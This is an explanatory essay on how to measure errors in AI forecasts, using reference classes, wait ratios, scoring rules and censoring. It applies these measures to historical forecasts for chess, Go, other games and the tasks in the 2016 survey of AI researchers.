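# Games, benchmarks and competitions as reference classes for AI forecasting

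## Reference classes and how forecast errors are measured

AI forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do a task, or how well they will do it by a given date. Forecasters draw on surveys of researchers, prediction markets, extrapolations from computing power and the judgment of people who build the systems. Few of their forecasts have come due, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this shortage among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation. Anyone checking a new estimate against old ones therefore has few to choose from, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose.

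Suppose two people are forecasting when AI will do AI research without human help, and each starts with a guess of ten years. One recalls that computers beat the best players of the board game Go, and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students, sooner than most forecasters expected. This person cuts the guess to five years. The other recalls that driverless cars took far longer than their developers had promised, and raises the guess to twenty. Both have corrected for past errors in the same way, but their forecasts now differ by a factor of four, and applying the method more carefully would not make them agree.

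One argument for later dates is that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so current projections are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this argument in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. There was real over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, though later writers often exaggerated it. But the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined may contain fewer independent opinions than its length suggests, because about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

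### The outside view

The idea of correcting a forecast by looking at similar cases goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand, such as a novel's author, style and plot, from what the forecaster knows about how such cases turn out, such as the sales of novels in general. They argued that people rely on what they know about the case at hand even when they know little about it.

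In the 1970s, Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. He recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the members privately estimated how long the draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert had known this record when he made his own estimate but had not connected the two. Kahneman and Tversky later called reasoning from the details of one's own project the inside view, and reasoning from the record of similar projects the outside view. Those similar projects form a reference class, which is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges close enough to a new case for their outcomes to guide the forecast.

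Inside views of projects tend to be too optimistic because a planner who considers risks one at a time can dismiss each as unlikely and overlook their combined effect. For example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. With ten such independent hazards, each carrying a 10% risk, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. This error, known as the planning fallacy, makes people expect completion too soon. It fits the forecasts for driverless cars but cannot explain why milestones such as Go came earlier than expected, so generalising from those milestones requires a different explanation of the error.

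Kahneman and Tversky also explained how far to move a forecast toward the class average, which depends on how well the forecaster can predict. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps 60% of the distance from the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the publisher's hunches have no predictive value, the forecast should be 4,000 for every book. To make this correction, the two people forecasting research automation would need an average for the class and a measure of their own skill, and they have neither.

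Forecasters also cannot easily agree on a reference class, because any event belongs to many classes and its probability can change with the class chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Automated AI research, for example, can be classed as a case of computers overtaking experts at an intellectual task, of automating an occupation, or of a technology whose own builders forecast its arrival. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the example of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who put AI in the class of computing technologies that improve exponentially and so made an exponential forecast.

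Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for estimating the cost of railways and roads. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he says a reference class should be broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects, whereas Go and the Olympiad provide only two cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant record.

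They did suggest a way around part of the difficulty, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the two projects overran their budgets are easier, because overruns reflect how realistic planners are, and planners have much in common. People who argue from Go use the same approach. They claim that forecasts about Go and forecasts about research go wrong for the same reasons, though hardly anyone thinks that playing Go resembles doing research. The reference class is then a set of forecasts, and the outcomes are their errors. Whether errors about Go and errors about research have common causes remains an empirical question.

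### Scored milestones and open-ended capabilities

One reason they might not is that Go has a score. A scored milestone is a target that anyone can tell has been reached by looking at a result, such as a match win, a medal threshold, or a percentage on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems). An open-ended capability has no agreed test for whether a system has reached it. Three features distinguish scored milestones from open-ended capabilities.

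A scored milestone, such as winning a game of Go, has a fixed rule for success. With looser targets somebody has to judge, and the judgment can be hard even in hindsight. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when various tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Six and a half years later, Levermore (2023) reviewed 32 of these tasks and judged that 10 had become feasible, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 that reflects uncertainty about what had already happened. Forecasting platforms try to prevent such uncertainty with resolution criteria, written rules that decide whether an event has occurred, but the broader the capability, the more the wording matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and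 2116 for the full automation of labour, though many readers would consider these nearly the same event.

Games and benchmarks also measure partial progress. A program's playing strength or benchmark score rises before it reaches the milestone, so forecasters can extrapolate a trend and developers can see which changes help. Partial progress on an unproved mathematical conjecture is much harder to measure, because an incomplete proof may be worth nothing.

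Games can also be repeated quickly and safely. A Go program can play against itself millions of times, but a car on a public road can kill someone, and a research project may take months to run and years to show its value.

Many targets have only some of these features. A conjecture has a strict rule for success and costs little to attempt, but gives little sign of partial progress. Progress on driverless cars can be measured by the distance they cover between human interventions, but attempts are expensive and people dispute what counts as "driverless". Some research tasks, such as making a given program run faster, can be scored, but research automation as a whole has no score. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments revisit their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, but there is no agreed unit for counting research. If scored milestones do share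 a bias, these mixed cases are the place to look for the feature that causes it.

There is reason to expect better forecasts where the three features are present. Drawing on research into expert judgment, Armstrong and Sotala conclude that experts do well when the task repeats, they get feedback, objective analysis is possible, and the problem can be broken into parts. Forecasts of human-level AI meet almost none of these conditions. In the 95 dated predictions they examined, experts and non-experts alike favoured dates 15 to 25 years away, as had people whose predictions had already failed. At the opposite extreme, Kahneman and Tversky report that weather forecasters' stated uncertainty about the next day's temperature closely matched the outcomes. Meteorologists get an answer every day, whereas someone who forecasts the year in which a computer will win at Go gets only one, so the score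 helps the people building the system more than it trains the forecaster.

### Measuring a miss

AI forecasts mainly answer either date questions, about when something will happen, or score questions, about what the result will be on a fixed date.

The wait ratio is a convenient measure for date forecasts. It is the actual time until the milestone divided by the forecast time. If a forecaster in 2020 predicts a milestone for 2030 and it is reached in 2024, the wait ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. A ratio below 1 means the milestone came early. An ordinary average of these ratios can mislead. If one milestone takes half the forecast time (0.5) and another takes double (2), the errors are equal and opposite, but the average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that milestones tend to come late. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two ratios' product, is 1. Small errors in short forecasts can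 also produce extreme ratios. If a milestone is forecast to take one year and takes two, the ratio is 2, but if it is forecast to take 20 years and takes 25, the ratio is only 1.25, despite the five-year error.

Forecast times can depend on how the question is worded. When researchers in the 2016 survey were asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of creating a top-forty song, their median answer was ten. When they were asked for the probability of this happening within ten years, their median answer was 27.5%, not 50%. Levermore compared the two wordings for ten tasks and found that the probability wording produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. A wait ratio of 0.9 or 1.1 may therefore reflect only the wording of the question.

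For score questions, the measure is the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 35% next June, with a 10% chance of a score below 20% and a 10% chance of one above 60%. A score of 60% would fall at the 90th percentile. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. A high percentile means faster progress than forecast on a score question but slower progress on a date question, because later dates are at the high end of the distribution.

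Percentiles also distinguish overconfidence from a tendency to predict too high or too low, which people often confuse. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. This shows overconfidence, but not whether the estimates were too high or too low. Ten outcomes split between the 1st and 99th percentiles of a forecaster's predictions show that the ranges are too narrow, while ten at the 99th show that the forecaster also tends to predict too low. Even that evidence would be weaker than ten independent cases if all ten benchmarks were due on the same day, because a single unexpectedly good year for AI would raise all ten results.

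When a forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a deadline, the usual measure of error is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random gives about 0.33.

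When the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes in a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 0%, where lower is better. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The unsquared gap is improper, because the same forecaster would expect the best score by saying 0%. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated the failure times of 10,000 products along with five invented forecasters. Under an improper rule, a forecaster who systematically expected failures too soon came first, ahead of one who had the same information and used it correctly.

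The Brier score has two drawbacks here. First, it depends on how often the events happen, so scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If only 5% of milestones arrive, a forecaster who gives every milestone a 5% chance scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about which ones will arrive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that the score puts too much weight on questions with a high base rate. Second, it doesn't show whether forecasts were too early or too late, because squaring removes the sign of the error. Levermore recovered the direction by rescoring the forecasts twice, once with every forecast time multiplied by 1.5 and once with every time divided by 1.5. If the longer times score better, the original forecasts were too early, and if the shorter times score better, they were too late.

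### Why percentage points mislead

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly from near zero, then steeply through the middle, and flattening towards the top. The flat end is called saturation, where the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

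On such a curve, a gain of one percentage point represents more progress at some scores than at others. The log-odds scale corrects for this by replacing a score *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 2% to 4% moves the log-odds from −3.89 to −3.18, a step of 0.71. Going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, which is only slightly larger, although the gain in percentage points is five times as large. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so going from 80% to 90% is also a step of 0.81.

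Steady progress in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve in scores. If a system starts at 2% and gains 1.5 units of log-odds a year, its scores in the following years are about 8%, 29%, 65%, 89% and 97%. A forecaster who extends the first year's gain of six points in a straight line will predict about 21% for the third year, when the system scores 65%. Extending the third year's gain of 36 points in the same way gives a perfect score for the fourth year, when the system scores 89%. Straight-line forecasts can therefore be too low or too high, depending on where along the curve they start. Since people tend to write forecasts about new benchmarks, when scores are low, this alone could produce a run of forecasts that were too cautious.

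A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite value on the scale. The scale also doesn't account for guessing, which yields 25% on average on a four-option multiple-choice test, or for mistakes in the answer key, which can put the true ceiling below 100%.

### Milestones that have not arrived

All these measures need an outcome, and many AI forecasts don't have one yet. Suppose forecasters say that each of ten milestones is ten years away, and someone checks after five years. Any milestone that has arrived must have come early, because those that will arrive on time or late are still outstanding. Statisticians call this kind of missing data censoring.

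Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived can make perfect forecasts look biased. Suppose each of ten milestones has an even chance of arriving within ten years, as forecast, with the same risk every year. About three will arrive in the first five years, with an average ratio of actual to forecast wait near 0.24. Someone who scores only those three will conclude that forecasters expect AI to take about four times as long as it does, even though the forecasts were correct.

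Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, lists technological milestones among the events prone to this bias and finds the effect in data from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Of 2,018 events with a known outcome in August 2024, only 35 had not yet reached their deadlines, and their outcomes were known because they had already happened. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The increase is small, but those events made up only 1.7% of the sample. The proportion could be much larger in a list of famous AI milestones, since people cite the Go match because it took place.

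Lehmann's remedy is to discard every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already come true. For the ten milestones, that would mean waiting another five years. If the forecasters also gave probabilities for earlier dates, one can instead compare the number of milestones reached so far with the number they expected by now. If they expected three and seven have been reached, the error is large.

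Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology prove a related result. Forecasts of the median time to an event can still be scored fairly when some events are known only not to have happened by the cut-off, but forecasts of the mean cannot. Two forecasters may agree about everything up to the cut-off but disagree about how long the remaining events will take. Their means will then differ, and no observation made before the cut-off can show which is better. Medians are therefore safer to compare for AI milestones.

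If a milestone is still unmet after its forecast date, we can calculate a minimum for the forecast's error. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling all the most difficult problems of science by 1978, a wait of 16 years. When Muehlhauser recounted the forecast in 2016, the wait had reached 54 years, so the wait ratio (actual wait divided by forecast wait) was at least 3.4.

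## Chess and Go

Chess has the longest run of dated AI forecasts with a known outcome. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records it as the first time a computer won a match against a reigning champion at standard tournament speed. People had been forecasting such a win for almost forty years. The earliest forecasts put the wait at about a quarter of its actual length, and some of the last put it at about five times its actual length.

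### Chess forecasts from 1958 to 1993

The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same passage, which *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces from the journal *Operations Research*, they predicted that within the same ten years a computer would also prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value. The chess forecast took 39 years to come true instead of ten, so its wait ratio is 3.9. Simon later put the error at a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

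John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was also too early. In 1968 he argued about computer chess with David Levy, then the Scottish champion, who bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, recall that Levy offered £500 and that the AI researcher Donald Michie, who was hosting Levy and McCarthy, took half of the bet. Levy won, and then won a second bet that covered five more years, so the wait ratio for McCarthy's side was at least 1.5.

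Around 1973, halfway through the first bet, Levy made a forecast that erred the other way, underestimating chess programs. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be…* quotes him speculating that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The rules did not let machines hold the International Master title, but machines reached that standard well before 2000. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) describe Deep Thought, the machine they built at Carnegie Mellon University, in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters and 50% in ten games against grandmasters. Levy's forecast implied a wait of at least 27 years, but the actual wait was at most 17, so the ratio of actual to forecast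 time was 0.63 or less.

Kasparov's own forecast was worse. When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in California. Kasparov had expected a wait of at least twelve years and it lasted less than one, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is below 0.1.

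Experts were divided. At a computing conference in 1984, a panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, 43 computer scientists and strong players were asked in what year a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn published the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. Jay Whitley summarised them in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on the internet forum Usenet.

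The mean answer was 2005, which gives a wait ratio of 0.5 (8 years against 16). Whitley judged the median to be about 2000, which gives 0.73 (8 against 11). The mean understates how late the group expected the event to be, because it leaves out anyone who answered "never", as David Cahlander did. A median can include such answers, but Whitley's figure is a reader's estimate. A true median of 1997 would mean the typical respondent was exactly right, while 2003 would lower the ratio to 0.57.

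The spread of answers is better supported. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chip, answered 1994. Larry Kaufman said 1995, the programmer Robert Hyatt 2000 and Levy 2014. All four knew the programs as well as anyone, yet their answers spanned twenty years, for an event that turned out to be eight years away.

Whitley put the same question to the Usenet group in March 1993, and seven people named a date or ruled the event out. Their answers were 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2010–2020, 2020 and never. The median is 2008, for a ratio of about 0.3. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it gives no sign that forecasts improved as the event came closer.

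The wording also mattered, because the question did not specify whether the computer had to win a single game or a match. One member of the group expected a computer to win a game against the champion in 1996 but a match only in 2020. He was right about the game, which Deep Blue won in February 1996, but it won a match just 15 months later. The person who answered "never" thought a champion would refuse to play a match once machines were obviously improving, which is a forecast about Kasparov's willingness to play and not about computers.

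### Rating trends and expert judgment

Chess organisations give each player a numerical rating based on results against other rated players. An average tournament player has a rating of about 1500. Programs that play in tournaments are rated too, so by the 1980s there were two decades of measurements. In 1986 Levy extended the trend in program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and found that it would reach world-champion level in 1994, which was three years too early, a wait ratio of 1.4. The date he personally predicted in Edmonton in 1989 was seventeen years too late.

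| Forecast made | Forecaster | Year forecast | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | 1968 | 3.9 |
| 1986 | Levy, from program ratings | 1994 | 1.4 |
| 1989 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 1.6 |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | about 2000 | 0.7 |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, mean | 2005 | 0.5 |
| 1989 | Levy, personal answer | 2014 | 0.3 |
| 1993 | Usenet group, median | 2008 | 0.3 |
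| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010 to 2020 | 0.2 |

Hyatt also did worse than the trend. He explained that he moved his forecast from 2000 to the 2010s because he had spent years on one problem, the isolated passed pawn, which has no neighbouring pawns to defend it and no enemy pawn in its way. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search far enough ahead to do so. He concluded that programs needed much better chess knowledge before they could threaten Kasparov.

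In the same discussion, Hyatt estimated that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs. According to Hsu and colleagues, the top program's rating passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990, so the best rating had been rising by about 50 points a year. At that pace, programs would close a gap of 200 to 300 points in four to six years, or between 1997 and 1999 if counted from 1993. Hyatt could have made a nearly perfect forecast from these numbers, but he relied on his knowledge of the pawn problem instead.

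Chess programs improved steadily because faster computers let them search deeper. Looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the positions a program must examine by about six, if it uses the standard method of skipping lines that cannot matter. Each extra half-move added about 200 rating points. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes just under four years, so ratings rise by about 50 points a year. This progress did not require programmers to solve problems such as how to evaluate an isolated pawn, because deeper search made up for what the program did not understand. AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best programs rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress.

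The people building the winning machine allowed too little time, whereas Hyatt, who was watching a rival's project, allowed too much. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected Deep Thought's successor to play its first game in 1992, and thought its speed alone might well make it stronger than Kasparov. If this is read as a forecast of 1992, the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 3.5. The error looks like the planning fallacy, since the project was their own.

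Levy's record also shows why forecasts need a written source. In February 2016, in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalled publishing an article in the 1980s that predicted a program would first beat a reigning champion in 1997. He did not mention 1994 or 2014. The article may be the work that Whitley's summary dates to 1986, in which case one of the two accounts gives the wrong forecast year. Anyone who relied on his recollection would give him a wait ratio of 1, a perfect forecast, and would miss the answer he gave in Edmonton.

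People also disputed whether 1997 was the right date to score against. Crocker (1997), in an online exchange about Simon and Newell's forecast, objected that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the championship. Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, placed Deep Blue only among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. If computers really reached the champion's level in 2000, the Edmonton median was exactly right, so its small error depends on what counts as success. Simon and Newell were far too early on any reasonable date, and Hyatt's 1993 forecast was still far too late.

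### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Levy correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and from then on he told "anyone who would listen" that world-champion level would take until about 2035. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

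Levy's wait ratio is 0.54 counted from 1994 (22 actual years against 41 forecast) and 0.21 counted from 2011 (5 against 24). He kept repeating the forecast, and the ratio gets worse every year that a forecaster keeps a date that proves too late. His date was 19 years too late whichever starting year is used, a bigger miss than his chess forecast, which gave 2014.

He gave two reasons for expecting a long wait. The first was that Go has more possible moves, with 361 at the start of a game compared with 20 in chess. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a typical position offers 35 moves in chess and 250 in Go. Over a whole game, this gives about 10¹²³ lines of play in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Faster computers therefore added much less search depth in Go, and the arithmetic behind the chess trend did not apply to it.

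Levy's second reason was that strong Go players cannot explain why one position is better than another. They say that a group of stones has good "shape", but cannot define the term precisely enough for a programmer to use. Allis had similarly reported that a beginner who had played a few hundred games knew enough patterns to defeat the best program of 1994, and that deeper search could not hide programs' poor knowledge of patterns the way it did in chess.

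Amateur Go ranks run from high kyu numbers for weak players down to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan. Allis put the best programs between 8 and 10 kyu in the early 1990s. The conference review *Computer Go 1984–2000* found them still far behind programs for most other games. In 2004 van den Herik, a Dutch specialist in computer games, expected slow, step-by-step progress in games to last until at least 2010, and even longer in Go. In April 2007 a program called Zen stood at 2 kyu, a gain of six to eight ranks in about 15 years, or about half a rank a year. At this pace programs would have reached 5 dan in about 2019, and the world's best players are several ranks stronger than that. The estimate is rough because the ranks come from different rating systems, but it suggests that Levy's forecast of 2035 was reasonable given the trend.

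Zen reached 5 dan in May 2011, after four years instead of twelve. *Is Go the Next Human Bastion to Crumble?* (Hartmann, 2011) credits Monte Carlo methods for the rapid progress of Go programs. A program using Monte Carlo tree search plays many games from the current position to the end, choosing moves partly at random. It counts which first moves win most often and runs more trials of those. Simple rules decide who has won a finished game, so no expert has to explain what good shape is. Levy did not change his date, even though the new method had removed his second obstacle.

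Hartmann extrapolated the recent trend, as Levy had done for chess in 1986. He wrote that if Zen kept improving at the same rate, it would play at professional level "within a few years". A little over four years later, in October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, by five games to none. Hartmann's loosely worded forecast was therefore about right.

But Zen's own trend did not continue to that point. In March 2012 Zen beat a top-ranked professional with a four-stone handicap, which is still large, and then progress slowed. In *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, lecture slides dated 22 October 2015, Tsan-sheng Hsu (not the Hsu who designed Deep Thought's chip) noted that there had been no major breakthrough in Go since 2012. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui earlier that month, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016.

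Deep learning made the difference. DeepMind trained large neural networks on positions from strong players' games to judge positions and suggest moves, then combined the networks with Monte Carlo search. Levy explained his error by saying he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, would decide to take on Go. The arrival of a new team with large resources is hard to predict from a trend in existing programs' ratings. But money alone had not been enough before. Allis noted in 1994 that large prizes were already on offer for strong Go programs and that talented players were writing such programs.

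A version of the method that eventually succeeded in Go also existed by 1994. Allis described TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose neural network had played 1.5 million training games against itself and had come close to world-champion level. He concluded that such networks could capture patterns in backgammon as well as the best human players could. He still expected humans to stay ahead in Go for at least another decade, and they stayed ahead for two. Someone who saw the promise of neural networks in 1994 would still have had no way to work out when they would surpass humans at Go.

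### Forecasts for fifteen games

People remember Levy's forecast for Go, and Kasparov's, because they failed so badly. A fairer test needs a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known. *Which games will survive?* (Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg, 1991) contains forecasts made in 1990 of how well computers would play fifteen games in 2000. It uses five levels: amateur, grandmaster, world champion, clearly stronger than the champion, and solved, meaning that the result of perfect play is known.

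They expected researchers to have solved five of the games by 2000. Two of these were not real forecasts, because Connect Four had already been solved, as had qubic, a three-dimensional form of noughts and crosses, though they did not know about the qubic solution. Of the other three, nine men's morris was solved in 1993, and go-moku, or five in a row, was also solved on time. Allis helped to solve go-moku himself, so that forecast was partly a plan. The African board game awari was solved in 2002, two years late, according to *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023).

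The group forecast that programs would play another five games above the champion's level: checkers, Othello, backgammon, Scrabble and renju, a stricter form of five in a row. When Allis reviewed the list in 1994, programs had clearly reached that level only in Othello, and Logistello confirmed this in 1997 by beating the world champion 6–0. Checkers and backgammon programs were close. The checkers champion Marion Tinsley had beaten Chinook by only four wins to two, with 33 draws, and TD-Gammon had lost to a former backgammon champion by 40 points to 39. Allis thought the forecast for renju under professional rules should have been lower, at grandmaster level.

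The three forecasters expected programs to reach world-champion level in chess and in draughts, the form of checkers played on a 10 by 10 board. Programs did so in chess in 1997. The best draughts program ranked only about 40th in the world in 1994, halfway through the forecast period. The three also expected grandmaster level in Chinese chess and bridge, but by 1994 Allis already considered the bridge forecast somewhat optimistic.

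For Go they expected amateur level, and they were right. Allis added in 1994 that any dan rank by 2000 would exceed his expectations, and even in 2008 Tsan-sheng Hsu's slides put the best programs between 1 and 4 kyu. Go later produced the most famous surprise, although the forecast for it had been one of the safest on the list. A forecast that computers will not master a game by some date is correct every year until they do, so a long run of correct forecasts is little help in predicting when they will.

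Hsu's slides also list forecasts, made in 2000, that awari, checkers and Othello would be solved by 2010. Awari was solved in 2002 and checkers in 2007, but Müller dates the solution of Othello to 2023, for a wait ratio of 2.3. The forecasts for 2010 also put bridge at grandmaster level and full-sized Go at amateur level, the same levels as in the earlier list for 2000. The Go forecast was correct, as the best programs of 2010 were amateurs at about 1 dan.

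Across both lists, the forecasts were clearly wrong for awari, Othello, bridge and professional renju, and in all four cases the forecasters expected too much of computers. None of the games had a surprise like Go's in 2016, when a program played better than expected. This is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate machines at games, although the five levels are too coarse to show every surprise. "Amateur" covers everyone from a beginner to a player just below professional standard, so a program could improve a great deal without making the forecast wrong. The forecasters were also specialists who wrote game programs, and the public may have had different expectations.

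Later accounts can make progress look more sudden than it was. Science News (1997) quoted Matthew Ginsberg, who organised an event for champion programs, as saying that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level in any of seven games, including Othello. But by Allis's account, Othello programs had been playing at the world champion's level since 1980, when one won a game against the champion.

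These games do not yield a useful single correction factor. Across Simon and Newell's forecast, Levy's rating trend, the Edmonton median, and Levy's Go forecast, the geometric mean of the wait ratios is 1.2 if the Go forecast is counted from 1994, which would suggest that computers tend to arrive slightly late. If the Go forecast is counted from 2011, the mean falls just below 1 and the bias disappears.

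The size of the errors is more informative. Simon and Newell's chess forecast missed by 29 years. By the late 1980s, when forecasters had two decades of ratings, Levy's trend and the Edmonton median each missed by about three years, although some individual experts still missed by much more. Go programs also had ranks, but Levy's forecast for Go missed by 19 years. Past scores helped forecasters as long as programs kept improving in the same way, as chess programs did until the champion lost. Go programs changed method twice in the decade before the milestone, which a trend based on older programs could not have predicted.

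## The 2016 survey of AI researchers: games and other tasks together

The chess and Go forecasts came from different people in different decades. If their errors differ from errors about other tasks, the cause could be the task, the forecaster or the date. A survey from May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, avoids most of this problem because a single group of AI researchers made forecasts about games, essays, code, translation and robots.

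For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw a random four of the survey's 32 tasks, so each task had between 24 and 52 raters. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median for a single wording can therefore be based on a dozen or so people.

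AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians for each wording separately, while Grace and colleagues combined the two wordings by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The results differ for some tasks. Researchers who answered in years expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 7 years, but the combined figure is 9.6. For beating the best Go players after no more practice than a human gets, the figures are 8.5 and 17.6. Later scorings are based on the answers in years, as is the table below.

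### Forecasts and outcomes

The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), judged which tasks AI had achieved by June 2023. The table shows his verdicts on half of the 32 tasks. For overdue tasks, the wait ratio is a minimum.

| Task | Median forecast (years) | Year met | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games** | | | |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 2019 | 1.0 |
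| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | unmet | over 1.7 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from screen video | 5 | unmet | over 1.4 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | unmet | over 1.4 |
| Beat the best Go players with human amounts of training | 8.5 | unmet | not yet due |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | unmet | not yet due |
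| Match a novice at a random game after 10 minutes' play | 10 | unmet | not yet due |
| **Other tasks** | | | |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 2022 | 1.2 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 | unmet | over 1.2 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 2023 | 1.0 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 | unmet | 1.0 or more |
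| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 10 | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 10 | unmet | not yet due |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 | unmet | not yet due |

Alexander counted six tasks that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, which suggests no overall bias. But none of the six early tasks involved winning a game. They were writing Python code, transcribing speech, answering two kinds of questions, producing video from a new camera angle, and explaining a program's moves in a game. Only Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, fell outside the range that researchers had given. They had put a 90% chance on AI mastering it within six years.

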